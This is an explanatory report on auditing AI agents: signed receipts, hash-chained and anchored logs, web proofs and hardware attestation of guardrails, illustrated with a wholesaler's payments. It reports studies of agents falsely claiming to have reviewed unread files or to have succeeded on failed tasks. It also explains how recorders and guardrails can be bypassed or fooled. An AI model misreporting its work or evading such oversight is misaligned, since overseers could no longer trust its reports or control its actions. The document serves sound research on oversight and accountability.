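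The keeper can also publish its roots where everyone can read them and nobody can alter them, which is called *anchoring*. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) compare anchoring methods, including a signed digest, a transparency log, a timestamping service and a public blockchain. They argue that only the blockchain works when the two sides of a dispute have not agreed in advance on whom to trust. They concede that a transparency log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler for parties that already have a contract, such as a wholesaler and its auditor. Kühlewind and Birkholz do not assume that one transparency log is enough. A company that worries about a corrupt log should register its records with several and check that they agree.

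Anchoring doesn't preserve the receipts. If the operator loses them and nobody else has a copy, the published root proves that a log existed but not what was in it.

### What a receipt contains

Several groups have proposed formats for agent receipts, and none has become a standard. Sahu's draft of August 2026 cites seven other Internet-Drafts that specify signed or chained records of what agents do. In Sahu's own format, the receipt for the wholesaler's payment would look roughly like this:

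| Field | For the 4,800 euros |
|---|---|
| `step_id` | A number or name that no other receipt in the log has |
| `action_id` | The kind of action, here a bank payment |
| `params` | Supplier 17, 480,000 cents |
| `success` | True |
| `ts_ms` | The time in milliseconds, by the clock of the recording machine |
| `actor` | The names of the agent and the user (optional) |
| `prev_hash` | The SHA-256 hash of the previous receipt |
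| `public_key`, `signature` | The signer's public key and signature |

The amount is in cents because programs differ in how they write decimals. One might write 4800 and another 4800.0, which mean the same thing but have different hashes. Every format has to deal with this. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) has the signer convert the receipt to a standard layout before signing. Sahu also fixes a layout for the signature, but computes the chain's hashes from the previous receipt exactly as stored, so a verifier can check the chain without agreeing on a layout.

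Farley's receipts record which tool the agent tried to use and whether the gate allowed the call, refused it, limited its rate or held it for approval. They can also include a hash of the policy the gate applied. If the agent tries to pay 5,200 euros and the gate refuses, the refusal gets its own receipt, so an auditor can look for failed attempts as well as payments.

However, Farley makes the link to the previous receipt optional. If a receipt has no link, the auditor cannot tell from it whether it is the first of a chain or not part of one. She therefore has to know in advance that the operator promised a chain.

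### From logging to auditing

The architecture by Kühlewind and Birkholz is meant to connect such receipts into a trail that runs across companies. They contrast it with a traditional log, which typically records an event such as "payment executed" without linking it to what the user asked for, who approved it or how the agent got its authority. An auditor needs those links to judge whether the payment was proper.

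Their proposal therefore has four types of record. An *interaction record* contains an instruction or approval, such as an employee agreeing to the payment. A *delegation record* shows the agent passing some of its authority to the sub-agent. An *authorisation transition record* shows a change in permissions, such as the wholesaler's withdrawal at 10:00 of permission to pay supplier 31. An *action record* describes the payment order at the point where it takes effect. A shared identifier connects the records, so an auditor can work out which permissions were in force when an order reached the bank at 10:40.

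The wholesaler, the agent and the bank each record their own part. Kühlewind and Birkholz want records stored separately from the agent. Important records also go to a transparency log before they leave the operator's systems, or as soon as there is a network connection. Until they are logged, the operator can change them.

Competitors would learn a great deal about the wholesaler from a public log of payments. Under the proposal, the parties can register only a hash and keep the content elsewhere. Even so, each registration reveals that something happened and when, and the shared identifier can reveal which companies worked together.

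In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF in May for a "birds of a feather" session, the exploratory meeting that often precedes a new working group. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, and the request's public history contains no reason.

The session took place in November, at the IETF's meeting in San Francisco. The agenda included "Logging vs Auditing" in Kühlewind's overview and set aside half an hour for open discussion of the scope and a draft charter. It excluded presentations of particular solutions, so the competing receipt formats were not up for decision. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) describes identifying agents as a recurring theme of the whole meeting, although she found much of the discussion familiar from decades of work on identity and accountability. In early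 December, it was still unclear whether the session would lead to a working group.

### What two prototypes record, and at what cost

Agent Flight Recorder, which Bindschaedler and colleagues published in September 2026, combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and anchoring. Each event has fields for the action the model proposed, the policy check, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. Further fields cover the documents the agent had read, the versions of its software and any delegation. The recorder groups events into batches, or *epochs*, and builds a Merkle tree with root $M_t$ for each. It then computes

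$$R_t = H(M_t \,\|\, R_{t-1})$$

and publishes $R_t$ on a blockchain. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next published value no longer fits.

They tampered with a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten different positions and counted how often the verifier noticed.

| Tampering | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With anchoring as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
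| Delete an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reorder entries | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Keep a second version | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The hash chain missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its hash. The Merkle tree caught these changes because it included every entry in the batch. But an attacker who controls the machine could recompute both, and only an anchored root or a copy stored elsewhere would then expose the change.

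The recorder is fast enough for almost any tool call. Plain logging took a median of 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes per event, compared with 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes for the full system. The paper's abstract describes the larger figures as overhead on top of plain logging, but they are totals. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds because the recorder signs a blockchain transaction at the end of each batch. The signing can happen in the background.

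Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost \$6,885 on Ethereum, but only \$2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it, at the fees assumed in the paper. Until a batch is anchored, whoever controls the machine can rewrite it. At one event per second, a batch fills in less than two minutes. An agent that makes 40 payments a day, with one event for each, would take two and a half days to fill a batch, so the wholesaler would do better to anchor at fixed intervals. Anchoring once an hour on the cheaper network would cost about \$20 a year at the same fees.

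An auditor can check a single event without reading the others. The recorder encrypts each event with its own key, derived from a key for the batch, and the operator hands over only the keys for the events being checked. But if a court orders the operator to hand over the batch key, all the events in that batch become readable.

Zhang's PunkGo *kernel*, published in February 2026, is a small program for agents on a personal computer, and only it can write to the log. When an agent submits an action, the kernel checks the agent's permissions and remaining budget, adds an entry to a Merkle tree and returns a receipt. This took a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds, and the kernel handled about 400 actions a second. With 10,000 entries, an inclusion proof had 14 hashes (448 bytes) and took 19 milliseconds to produce, because the program loads every hash in the tree. Zhang tried to test 100,000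 entries, but filling the log took too long.

Zhang lists completeness among the kernel's guarantees, meaning that every action submitted to the kernel gets an entry if the agent has the permission and budget for it. This is narrower than an auditor would want. In one test, all 15 permitted actions received entries and the five forbidden ones received none. Zhang chose not to record refusals, so an auditor could not see that the agent had tried to pay supplier 71.

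A larger gap is that the agent runs commands itself, and the kernel records only what the agent reports. If the agent makes a payment and doesn't report it, the log has no trace of it. Zhang also excludes an attacker with administrator access, who could stop the kernel, edit the database and rebuild the tree. That exclusion is reasonable for someone checking an agent on their own laptop, but it is a serious problem for a wholesaler who doubts the operator, because the operator has that access.

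Bindschaedler and colleagues state openly that completeness is not a goal of their recorder.

### Actions that avoid the recorder

A recorder produces a complete log only under complete mediation, when no action can reach the outside world by another path. For the wholesaler's payments, the recorder must hold the only key the bank accepts, and the agent must have no other way to log in. The recorder must also write its entry before it forwards the order, and refuse the order if it cannot write the entry. Otherwise, a crash could leave a payment without an entry.

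Gupta (2025), in *Verifiability-First Agents*, claims that under a design of this kind "an agent cannot perform an undetected operation", because every valid tool interaction passes through a wrapper between the agent and its tools. The wrapper hashes the input to each call, forwards the call, hashes the result and has a separate service sign a receipt. The service rejects any action outside the declared tools or without a receipt.

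The conclusion follows only if the agent cannot act outside those tool interactions. If it pays with the old bank password, the signing service never receives a request to reject. Gupta's design assumes that such paths are closed, but the wrapper does not close them.

A complete record is hard to ensure when an agent can execute code. The agents in Gupta's experiments could do this, as well as search and edit files. A single recorded call can start a script that contacts ten other services. The receipt contains only hashes of the script and its output, so an auditor would have to obtain the script and work out what it did. Recording at the level of the operating system would capture more of the agent's actions, but Zhang notes that operating-system recorders log individual system calls and cannot relate them to what the agent was trying to do.

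Gupta's results are also weaker than the claim. In 150 test episodes, the receipts made it possible to reconstruct the agent's actions perfectly in 85% of cases, compared with 73% for ordinary log monitoring. The average time to notice a violation fell from 21.8 to 11.9 seconds. The paper calls this a 12.4% improvement, though the figures in its table give about 45%, and it also reports two different false-alarm rates. None of the reported tests included an agent trying to get around the wrapper.

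An outsider also needs to know whether the operator closed the other paths, which the log cannot establish. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the recorder in a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated area of a processor that can attest which program it runs. The wholesaler could then check that the operator had not replaced the recorder with one that skips entries. This would make the recorder harder to bypass, but a payment made with the old password would still not pass through it.

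### Finding missing entries

The simplest aid is to number the receipts in sequence, so that a jump from 57 to 59 shows that one is missing. But this works only for actions that received a number, and if the operator's own recorder assigns the numbers, a payment that bypasses the recorder leaves no gap. The check is stronger if the bank numbers every payment from the account in sequence, whoever ordered it and by whatever route, and the agent's receipts must include that number. A payment made with the old password then uses up number 58, and the gap appears in the operator's log. If the missing payment is the latest one, the auditor also needs to ask the bank for its current number.

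The operator might also withhold a whole log. Sahu recommends a separate log for each signer, since two programs writing to one chain would break it. An operator with three recorders could therefore show the auditor two intact logs and withhold the third. To prevent this, the auditor can take the list of keys that the bank accepts for the account and ask for each key's log.

Another remedy is a record made by the service that receives the agent's request. When the bank receives the order for 4,800 euros, it signs its own receipt and sends a copy to the wholesaler or the auditor. The operator can still leave the payment out of its log, but the bank's receipt then contradicts the log. Kühlewind and Birkholz include such service records in their architecture and specify that the records describe the request as the service observed it, not as the agent reported it.

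Farley's draft has a field for matching the two sides' receipts. Each side hashes the agent's identifier, the type of action, the permission required and the time, and the same action should give the same hash on both. The times must be identical, so the two sides need to agree on which one to use. The hash covers the amount and payee only if the permission contains them. Otherwise, the auditor must compare them separately.

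A second signature adds little if the operator controls both keys. When evidence comes from another party, Farley requires the verifier to obtain that party's key from somewhere other than the receipt and to establish that the signer does not control that party. A bank easily meets the second requirement, but a "notary service" that belongs to the operator does not.

If the bank doesn't sign receipts, the auditor can use its ordinary statement and match every debit in March against the agent's 212 receipts. If the statement has 213 debits, one payment has no receipt, regardless of how the agent made it. This is the oldest of these methods and in some ways the best, because the bank lists every debit from the account and has its own reasons to get the list right. If employees pay bills from the same account, the extra debit may be theirs, so the agent should have its own account. The bank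 may also combine ten payments into one debit, and the auditor then needs the bank's breakdown.

All these methods find an unlogged payment only after the money has gone. An approach used in Certificate Transparency could prevent one. Major browsers reject a website's certificate unless it comes with signed promises from recognised logs to include it, so an unlogged certificate is of little use to a criminal. A bank could similarly refuse any order from the agent's account that arrives without proof that an independent log has recorded it. The old password alone would then not be enough to make a payment. The bank would have to apply the rule to every way of paying from the account, including its website and telephone service, and payments would stop whenever the log was down.

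Many of an agent's actions leave no outside record, such as a bank statement, that an auditor could compare with the log. An agent that sends an email leaves a record with the mail provider, which the auditor may be able to obtain. But if the agent reads the wholesaler's customer list from a file on the operator's server and uses what it learned in a job for a competitor, no outside party has a record that it read the file. An auditor can therefore often support the claim that the log contains every payment from one account, but rarely the claim that it contains everything the agent did.

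## Whether a recorded event took place

Receipt 41 contains the value "success: true" for the payment of 4,800 euros. Suppose the bank rejected the order because supplier 17 had closed its account. The log would still be intact and have an entry for every order, but this entry would be false.

Dai and colleagues tested whether a hash chain exposes false entries, using aider, a program that lets a language model edit code. They added a hash chain to aider's record and made aider write false entries as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs.

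Reading the record carefully doesn't help much either. In another test, readers judged whether records had been altered, including 115 that had each been changed in one place. One language model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the clean ones. Panels of three people caught 37% of the altered records.

### Agents' false reports of their own work

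An agent can give a false account of its work without anyone attacking it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, and compared each final report with the agent's tool calls. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Agents that made the false claim missed 58.2% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had looked at every file. The tasks were deliberately long and demanding, so the rates may be lower for a short job such as paying one invoice.

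Agents seem to make fewer false claims when someone else can check the result. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) analysed 9,876 simulated customer-service runs. Agents claimed success in 44–52% of failures when only they controlled the system, and in 3% when a simulated customer could also check it. The tasks also differed, so the check may not explain the whole difference.

### Receipts for tool calls

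When an agent contacts a bank, the model only writes the request. The harness makes the call and passes the answer back. Basu (2026) uses this division of work in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* to catch a model that misreports what a tool returned.

1. The harness calls the tool and writes a receipt with the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, and key facts such as names and amounts.
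2. It signs the receipt with HMAC, using a key that the model never sees.
3. The model gets the output and the receipt's identifier. It writes its answer and labels each claim according to its basis, for instance as tool output, as an inference or as unsupported.
4. A checking program looks up each receipt and compares it with the claim.

If the model writes "the bank has paid supplier 17" and the receipt contains "rejected", the program flags the sentence. If the model never sent the bank a request, it has no receipt to cite.

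Basu tested the system on 1,200 agent responses with an inserted falsehood and 600 without, in four languages.

| Falsehood in the response | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never took place | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact from the tool's output | 89.1% |
| A wrong number of results | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
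| A source the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

The check added about 12 milliseconds per response and raised a false alarm on 4% of clean responses. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six error types were equally common and their detection rates average 87%. Real errors may also be subtler than the inserted ones.

The harness signs these receipts, not the tool as the paper's title suggests, and the operator runs the harness. As with macaroons, anyone who holds the HMAC key can forge a receipt, so the operator could produce one for a bank reply that never came. The signature covers a hash of the output but not the result count or the extracted facts, so an auditor would need the output itself to check them. The system protects the wholesaler from a model's mistakes but not from a dishonest operator.

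Basu prefers receipts to zero-knowledge proofs of the model's computation, which take minutes per query. He also argues that such a proof can't distinguish a hallucination from a fact. If a model hallucinates the sentence "the bank has paid supplier 17", the proof still passes because the model computed the sentence correctly. This is right, but receipts have a similar weakness. If the bank's system returns "paid" by mistake, the receipt matches the model's claim and both are wrong. In Basu's test, 1.3% of the claims in the highest trust category were false, mostly because the tool's output contained an error.

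A receipt signed by the bank can expose a false entry in the operator's log as well as a missing payment. In Figuera's protocol, Sello, the agent presents a signed token that contains the wholesaler's public encryption key. The bank carries out or refuses the order and writes a receipt containing the result, such as "success" or "denied", and hashes of the request and the answer. It encrypts the receipt so that only the wholesaler can read it, signs it and sends it to a transparency log. Neither the agent nor the operator can change "denied" to "success" without the bank's key. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28, not counting the time to reach a real log. But services have little reason to take part, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

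An agent can also use a genuine receipt to support the wrong claim. If the wholesaler owes supplier 17 the same amount every month, the agent could use the bank's receipt for October as evidence that it paid November's invoice. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this kind of substitution with receipts that each tie one exact claim to its supporting passage, the version of the source and the steps the agent had taken up to that point.

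If the services don't sign, someone else can record the traffic. Dai and colleagues logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, the processes the harness started, and the files it changed, then compared this log with the harness's own record. They fixed the comparison rules in advance. Across 84 runs, they detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the clean records.

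In a harder test, the harness changed a software test's result from fail to pass before the model saw it, so the logged messages also contained the false result. The process log still revealed the change in all 11 cases, because the operating system had recorded the failure. For the wholesaler, the equivalent would be a recorder that the operator cannot alter, placed on the connection to the bank.

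### Proofs of a web session

The bank may refuse to sign receipts for agents, but it already has a website where customers can see their payments. The operator could save the page and show it to the auditor, but such a copy is easy to fake, even though the connection to the bank is encrypted.

The operator's computer connects to the bank's server over TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses. The server first proves its identity with a certificate, and then both sides authenticate their messages with shared keys. Since only these two computers have the keys, the operator's computer can verify that a message came from the bank. The auditor can't verify this, because the operator could have used the same keys to write the message itself.

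A *web proof* solves this by adding a witness, the *notary*, while the connection is open.

1. The operator's computer and the notary open the connection together. They use *secure multi-party computation*, a way of computing with a secret when each party holds only part of it. Neither has the complete keys, so the operator cannot forge a message from the bank.
2. The bank answers as it would answer any customer. It doesn't have to change anything, and the notary sees only encrypted data.
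3. The notary signs a commitment to the whole exchange.
4. The operator shows the auditor the lines with the payee, amount and status, and keeps the password hidden. The auditor checks these lines against the commitment, and then checks the notary's signature and the bank's certificate.

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for agents built around such proofs. Each agent has an *Agent Identity Document* that lists its model and tools and specifies how to verify each one, including which notary's key to use. The document also contains hashes of the code that builds each web request and extracts the result from the response. Without those hashes, the operator could extract the wrong line from a genuine page. A verifier accepts an output only if each step's proof is valid and the steps fit together.

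They measured how long a model took to answer a short request over the internet, with and without a notary:

| Model | No notary | First message with notary | 32nd message with notary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6 s | 5.3 s | 8.9 s |
| GPT-4o | 2.2 s | 3.3 s | 7.3 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 s | 2.5 s | 6.6 s |
| Mistral 8B | 0.9 s | 1.6 s | 6.0 s |
| Mistral 3B | 0.8 s | 1.3 s | 5.9 s |

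Grigor and colleagues say a notarised call typically takes less than three times as long as a direct call. By the 32nd message, however, four of the five models exceeded that, and the fastest took almost eight times as long. The added time depends on the amount of data to notarise, not on the size of the model, and the data grows because the agent resends the whole conversation with each message. A few extra seconds hardly matter for an invoice.

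They also built a trading agent that proves each decision. A decision took 5.8 seconds with web proofs for the model's answers and 4.2 seconds when the requests went through a proxy in a trusted execution environment. The proxy handles requests unencrypted, so they used it only for public market data.

Web proofs use a lot of bandwidth. The *Frequently Asked Questions* for TLSNotary, an open-source web-proof project, estimates that a 1-kilobyte request with a 100-kilobyte response requires the operator to upload about 39 megabytes. Proofs therefore take longer on slower connections. In TLSNotary's *alpha.14 Performance Improvements* (2026), the benchmark took 4.0 seconds on fibre and 14.9 seconds on cable. TLSNotary supports only the older TLS 1.2, and PSE, the Ethereum Foundation group that develops it, has paused work on TLS 1.3.

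The auditor also has to trust the notary, who could help the operator invent an entire session. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) explains that only someone who took part in the session can rule this out. The auditor could take part herself, but she would have to be online whenever the agent contacted the bank. If she arrives months later, she has to rely on a notary, or require signatures from several so that one corrupt notary is not enough to fake a session.

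Even with an honest notary, the operator can choose which records to show. It might ask a model ten times whether an invoice looks genuine and present only the one "yes", or show an old account page from before the bank reversed a payment. Grigor and colleagues leave both problems to future work.

They also assume that the server's answers are correct. This is fairly safe for the payment, because the bank's own books determine how much money the wholesaler has in its account. If the bank reports that it has debited 4,800 euros, it is unlikely to be wrong, though it may know less about whether supplier 17's bank has credited the money. A parcel company's tracking page is weaker evidence still, because it reports a physical event at a warehouse door.

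### The oracle problem

Suppose supplier 17 signs a delivery note for 40 cartons but never sends them. The agent checks the signature, finds that the note matches the invoice and pays 4,800 euros. If the wholesaler's payment rule requires a signed delivery note, the payment satisfies it. A web proof of the supplier's order page, which shows "delivered", would also pass verification. This evidence establishes that supplier 17 said it had delivered the cartons, but not that they arrived.

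Blockchain developers call this the *oracle problem*. An *oracle* is a source that supplies a program with information from outside. In *Two thousand years of the oracle problem*, Caldarelli and Ornaghi (2025) define the problem as the inability to know whether that information is authentic and unbiased, and they consider it mostly unsolved. NIST's *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019) gives the example of a purchase. A blockchain can record the payment, but it needs a sensor or a person to determine whether the item was shipped. NIST adds that other digital systems have the same difficulty.

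*Formalizing Oracle Trust Models for blockchain-based business applications* (2022) distinguishes data that is wrong at the source from correct data that someone corrupts or withholds in transit. Signatures and web proofs can detect corruption in transit, but not a false statement at the source. *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (2025) therefore calls the problem "inherently epistemological rather than purely technical". *ClaimReceipt* (2026), which proposes receipts for tests of agents, concedes that no receipt system can detect a false but internally consistent account of the facts.

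The signature on the delivery note is still useful because Supplier 17 cannot easily deny issuing the note, and the wholesaler can use it to claim the money back. That should deter a supplier that hopes for more orders, though not one that is about to disappear.

### Whether more attesters help

An obvious reply is to ask several parties. The wholesaler could require signed statements from the supplier, the carrier and its own warehouse, and pay if at least two of them confirm the delivery. Suppose each is wrong with probability $e = 0.1$, and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by another no more likely. The majority is then wrong with probability

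$$3e^2(1-e) + e^3 = 0.028,$$

and adding more attesters brings this as close to zero as the wholesaler likes.

The result changes if the attesters tend to be wrong together. *SoK* (2026), a survey of economic infrastructure for agents, proves that if each attester is wrong with probability $e$ and any two attesters' errors have correlation $\rho$, the majority can be wrong with probability at least $\rho e$, however many attesters there are. This happens, for example, if with probability $\rho$ they all copy one source, which is wrong with probability $e$, and otherwise each judges independently. With $\rho = 0.3$ and $e = 0.1$, the majority of a thousand such attesters is wrong at least 3% of the time, slightly more often than the majority of three independent ones (2.8%).

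Correlation doesn't always impose such a limit. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that as the number of attesters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the probability of circumstances in which each attester is more likely to be wrong than right. If rain makes every label a little harder to read, the majority of a large enough group still gets the answer right. But if 2% of deliveries have a false entry in a database that every attester consults, about 2% of the majority's answers stay wrong.

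Such circumstances are common in deliveries. The driver scans a label, and the carrier's website, the supplier's portal and the wholesaler's stock system all copy that scan. The wholesaler then has three signed statements that all rest on one observation. If five notaries witnessed the carrier's website, the wholesaler would only be more certain of what the website displayed. Even people who check the delivery themselves can make the same error, for instance if they all count sealed cartons without opening any.

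The attesters' past error rates are a poor guide to how often they will be wrong when the supplier is committing fraud. A carrier that depends on the supplier for most of its business may sign whatever the supplier asks. A dishonest supplier can also choose a delivery that it knows the attesters will get wrong.

Using several AI models to examine the delivery note and photographs has the same weakness. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) measured how often openly available models from different families err together. If each model is right 80% of the time, the measured correlations imply that even with an unlimited number of votes, the majority would be wrong about 4–18% of the time, which is 21–90% of a single model's error rate. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) warns that models from different companies may share training data,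 document indexes or software, and that users usually cannot find out whether they do. It recommends testing whether such models err independently.

A vote can also overrule the one attester who is right. If the supplier and the carrier confirm the delivery but the warehouse clerk found an empty loading bay, the supplier still gets paid under the majority rule. The wholesaler would do better to require the clerk's confirmation for every delivery, because she has seen the loading bay herself and her employer would lose the money. She might still sign without counting the cartons, and the wholesaler would probably not find out until its next stock count.

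## Which program ran, as attested by hardware

Suppose the operator has promised to run a gate that enforces the wholesaler's payment rule. The operator has published the gate's source code, and the wholesaler's auditor has read it. The bank then confirms that supplier 17 received 4,800 euros. The payment is correct, but the operator may have replaced the gate with one that lets everything through. The agent would have paid the same amount either way, so the wholesaler might not notice until a bad order goes out.

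*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) notes that an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model on a machine that somebody has tampered with. Zhou's certificates don't rule this out, because software under the operator's control reports which tools the agent has. In *remote attestation*, the processor does the reporting instead.

### How remote attestation works

The processor prevents everything else on the machine, including the operating system and its administrator, from reading or changing what is inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). Intel, AMD and ARM design processors with this feature.

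*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan et al., 2026) describes attestation as a way to show that a public program $f$, given an input $x$ and optionally a secret $s$, produced the output $r = f(x, s)$. For the wholesaler, $f$ could be the gate and the code that connects it to the agent. The invoice is then $x$, the agent's private instructions are $s$, and the order for 4,800 euros is $r$.

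1. The operator loads $f$ into the TEE. The hardware hashes it, and the result is the *measurement* $m$.
2. The program processes the invoice, produces the order and computes the commitment $d = H(x, r)$.
3. The hardware signs both values with a key that the operator cannot read, which gives the attestation $\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk_{\text{hw}}, (m, d))$.
4. The auditor checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the signing key to the chip vendor or cloud provider.
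5. She compares $m$ with the hash of the published program, and $d$ with the hash of the invoice and order in front of her.

If the operator changes one line of the gate, $m$ changes, and if it changes the order afterwards, $d$ no longer matches. Neither hash covers the agent's instructions, so the operator can keep them private.

The hardware signs whatever commitment the program gives it, so a program that let the operator type in any value for $d$ would also get a genuine signature. The auditor can rely on $d$ only because $m$ identifies the program and she can read in its source code that it computes $d$ from the real invoice and order.

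### What the verifier has to trust

The IETF's *RFC 9334*, the standard description of remote attestation, starts from a *root of trust*, a component that measures the others or signs their measurements. Here that component is the hardware, so the auditor has to trust the chip vendor to have designed it well and kept its keys secret. She also has to check the firmware version as well as the program, because a genuine signature from a processor with old firmware may not be reliable. In May 2026, AMD published firmware updates for flaws that affected its TEEs (AMD, 2026). Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* explains that after such a flaw, everyone involved has to install the updates before anyone can rely on attestation again.

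A cloud provider may also be part of the root of trust. In Nitro Enclaves, the TEE that Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers, AWS's own system isolates the program, measures it and signs the result. Jin and colleagues argue that this adds no new party to trust, because the developer already uses AWS to run the agent. That is true for the developer, but the wholesaler and its auditor may have had no say in choosing AWS.

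The measured code also has to be correct, because attestation only identifies the program. For example, a gate with a limit of 5,000 euros might compare amounts as text. Since "10000" sorts before "5000", the gate would let a payment of 10,000 euros through, and its measurement would still match the published code.

The hardware hashes the *binary*, the machine code that the processor runs, but the auditor has read the source code. She can compile the source herself and check that the result has the same hash. However, compilers often insert dates or file paths, so two honest builds of the same source may have different hashes. The developer can remove these differences, which makes the build *reproducible*. Otherwise, a separate build service can sign a statement that it made this binary from this source, but the auditor then has to trust that service too.

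Attestation usually covers only the program as loaded. If an attacker takes over the running gate through a security hole, $m$ stays the same. The *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft from the US research organisation MITRE, therefore calls for three layers of evidence, covering the platform, the software image and the software's behaviour while it runs. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes AEGIS, a system that attests whether an agent's observed actions fit its authorised job. Measuring the program would not have exposed the email that made the agent pay a criminal's account, because the declared program was running throughout.

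### A test with safety filters

Proof-of-Guardrail, the system Jin and colleagues published in March 2026, applies attestation to *guardrails*, programs that check an agent's messages or tool calls. A developer may advertise a guardrail and then skip or weaken it. Users can't check by inspecting everything, because the developer has reasons to keep the agent's instructions secret.

The system puts an open-source guardrail and a wrapper program into the TEE and measures them. It then loads the developer's private agent as the secret input $s$. The agent can reach a language model only through the wrapper, so the guardrail can check whatever passes between the agent and the model, including tool calls.

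Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and chat on services such as Telegram. They ran it in an AWS Nitro Enclave with GPT-5.1 as the model and tried two guardrails. Llama Guard 3 looks for unsafe content, and Loki checks factual claims by searching the web.

The verifier was tested with 10 changes to the guardrail's code, 100 one-byte changes to the attestation and 100 changes to the agent's response. It detected all 210, because the code changes produced a different measurement, the attestation changes an invalid signature and the response changes a different hash. This shows that the checks were implemented correctly. The test did not include attacks on the TEE itself or attempts to get a harmful message past the guardrail.

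The enclave slowed the agent down by 25–38%:

| Task | Without enclave | In the enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Response to a chat message | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Response to a factual question | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Producing an attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and checking one took 5. The rented computer cost \$0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the \$0.0104 for a small machine that can run OpenClaw without an enclave, mainly because the whole enclave has to fit in memory. The extra cost is still modest for a business, since a month of continuous use would cost about \$140 instead of \$8.

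The filter's quality is a more serious problem. Llama Guard found only 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of what it flagged as unsafe was harmless. Jin and colleagues therefore insist that nobody should advertise the attestation as proof of safety. Publishing the guardrail also helps a dishonest developer, who can test wordings on a private copy until one gets through. Jin and colleagues recommend that users demand guardrails that the wider community has tested and recognises as best practice, though no list of such guardrails exists yet.

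Another risk is that the unmeasured agent may be able to bypass the guardrail if it can run commands inside the enclave. Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the developer's part to text instructions that cannot run as code, but this would rule out many useful agents.

In their Telegram demonstration, a user asks whether to put \$20,000 of savings into a new cryptocurrency, and the agent advises against it and attaches an attestation. This also proves less than the general design would, because the commitment covers only the answer, $d = H(r)$, and not the question. If the wholesaler's agent worked this way, the operator could take an attested "yes, pay it" about one invoice and present it with another.

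### Attesting the model itself

In this experiment, GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard both ran on servers outside the enclave. The attestation therefore showed which program had requested the guardrail's verdict and used the reply, but not that Llama Guard had produced that reply. The program can check a server's certificate to confirm it has reached the right company, but Jin and colleagues leave the verifier to decide whether to trust that company.

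To attest the model, the operator must also run it on protected hardware. Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate from the main processor and its TEE. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the company builds a private signing key into its Blackwell GPUs during manufacture and never exposes it to software. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the GPU also starts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

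A GPU needs a *confidential virtual machine* to form a complete TEE (Intel, 2026). This is a protected environment on an Intel or AMD processor that holds the rest of the software and exchanges encrypted data with the GPU. A verifier therefore needs evidence from both chips. Intel's attestation service checks the processor and by default forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's service, which compares it with NVIDIA's published reference values. An organisation can run the comparison locally but still gets the reference values from NVIDIA.

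Outsiders can't easily judge how well all this works. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's design, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The researchers had to reconstruct how the parts fit together before they could test whether data stays protected as it moves between the two chips.

Intel's sample GPU results cover the chip type, firmware and driver, but not the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. To cover the weights, measured software in the virtual machine has to hash the weights file before it loads the model onto the GPU. If the model is open-weight, the auditor can download the same file and compare the hashes. Only the company that made a closed model knows the correct hash. Unless the company publishes it, the auditor can establish that the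 same model ran in March and April, but not which model.

Hardware protection slows a model only modestly. NVIDIA tested a model with 397 billion parameters on its B300 GPUs under fourteen different loads, and turning protection on reduced the text produced per second by between 1.0% and 7.5%. The company advertises 98% of normal performance, while the average across these tests was about 96%. A mathematical proof of the same computation would slow it far more.

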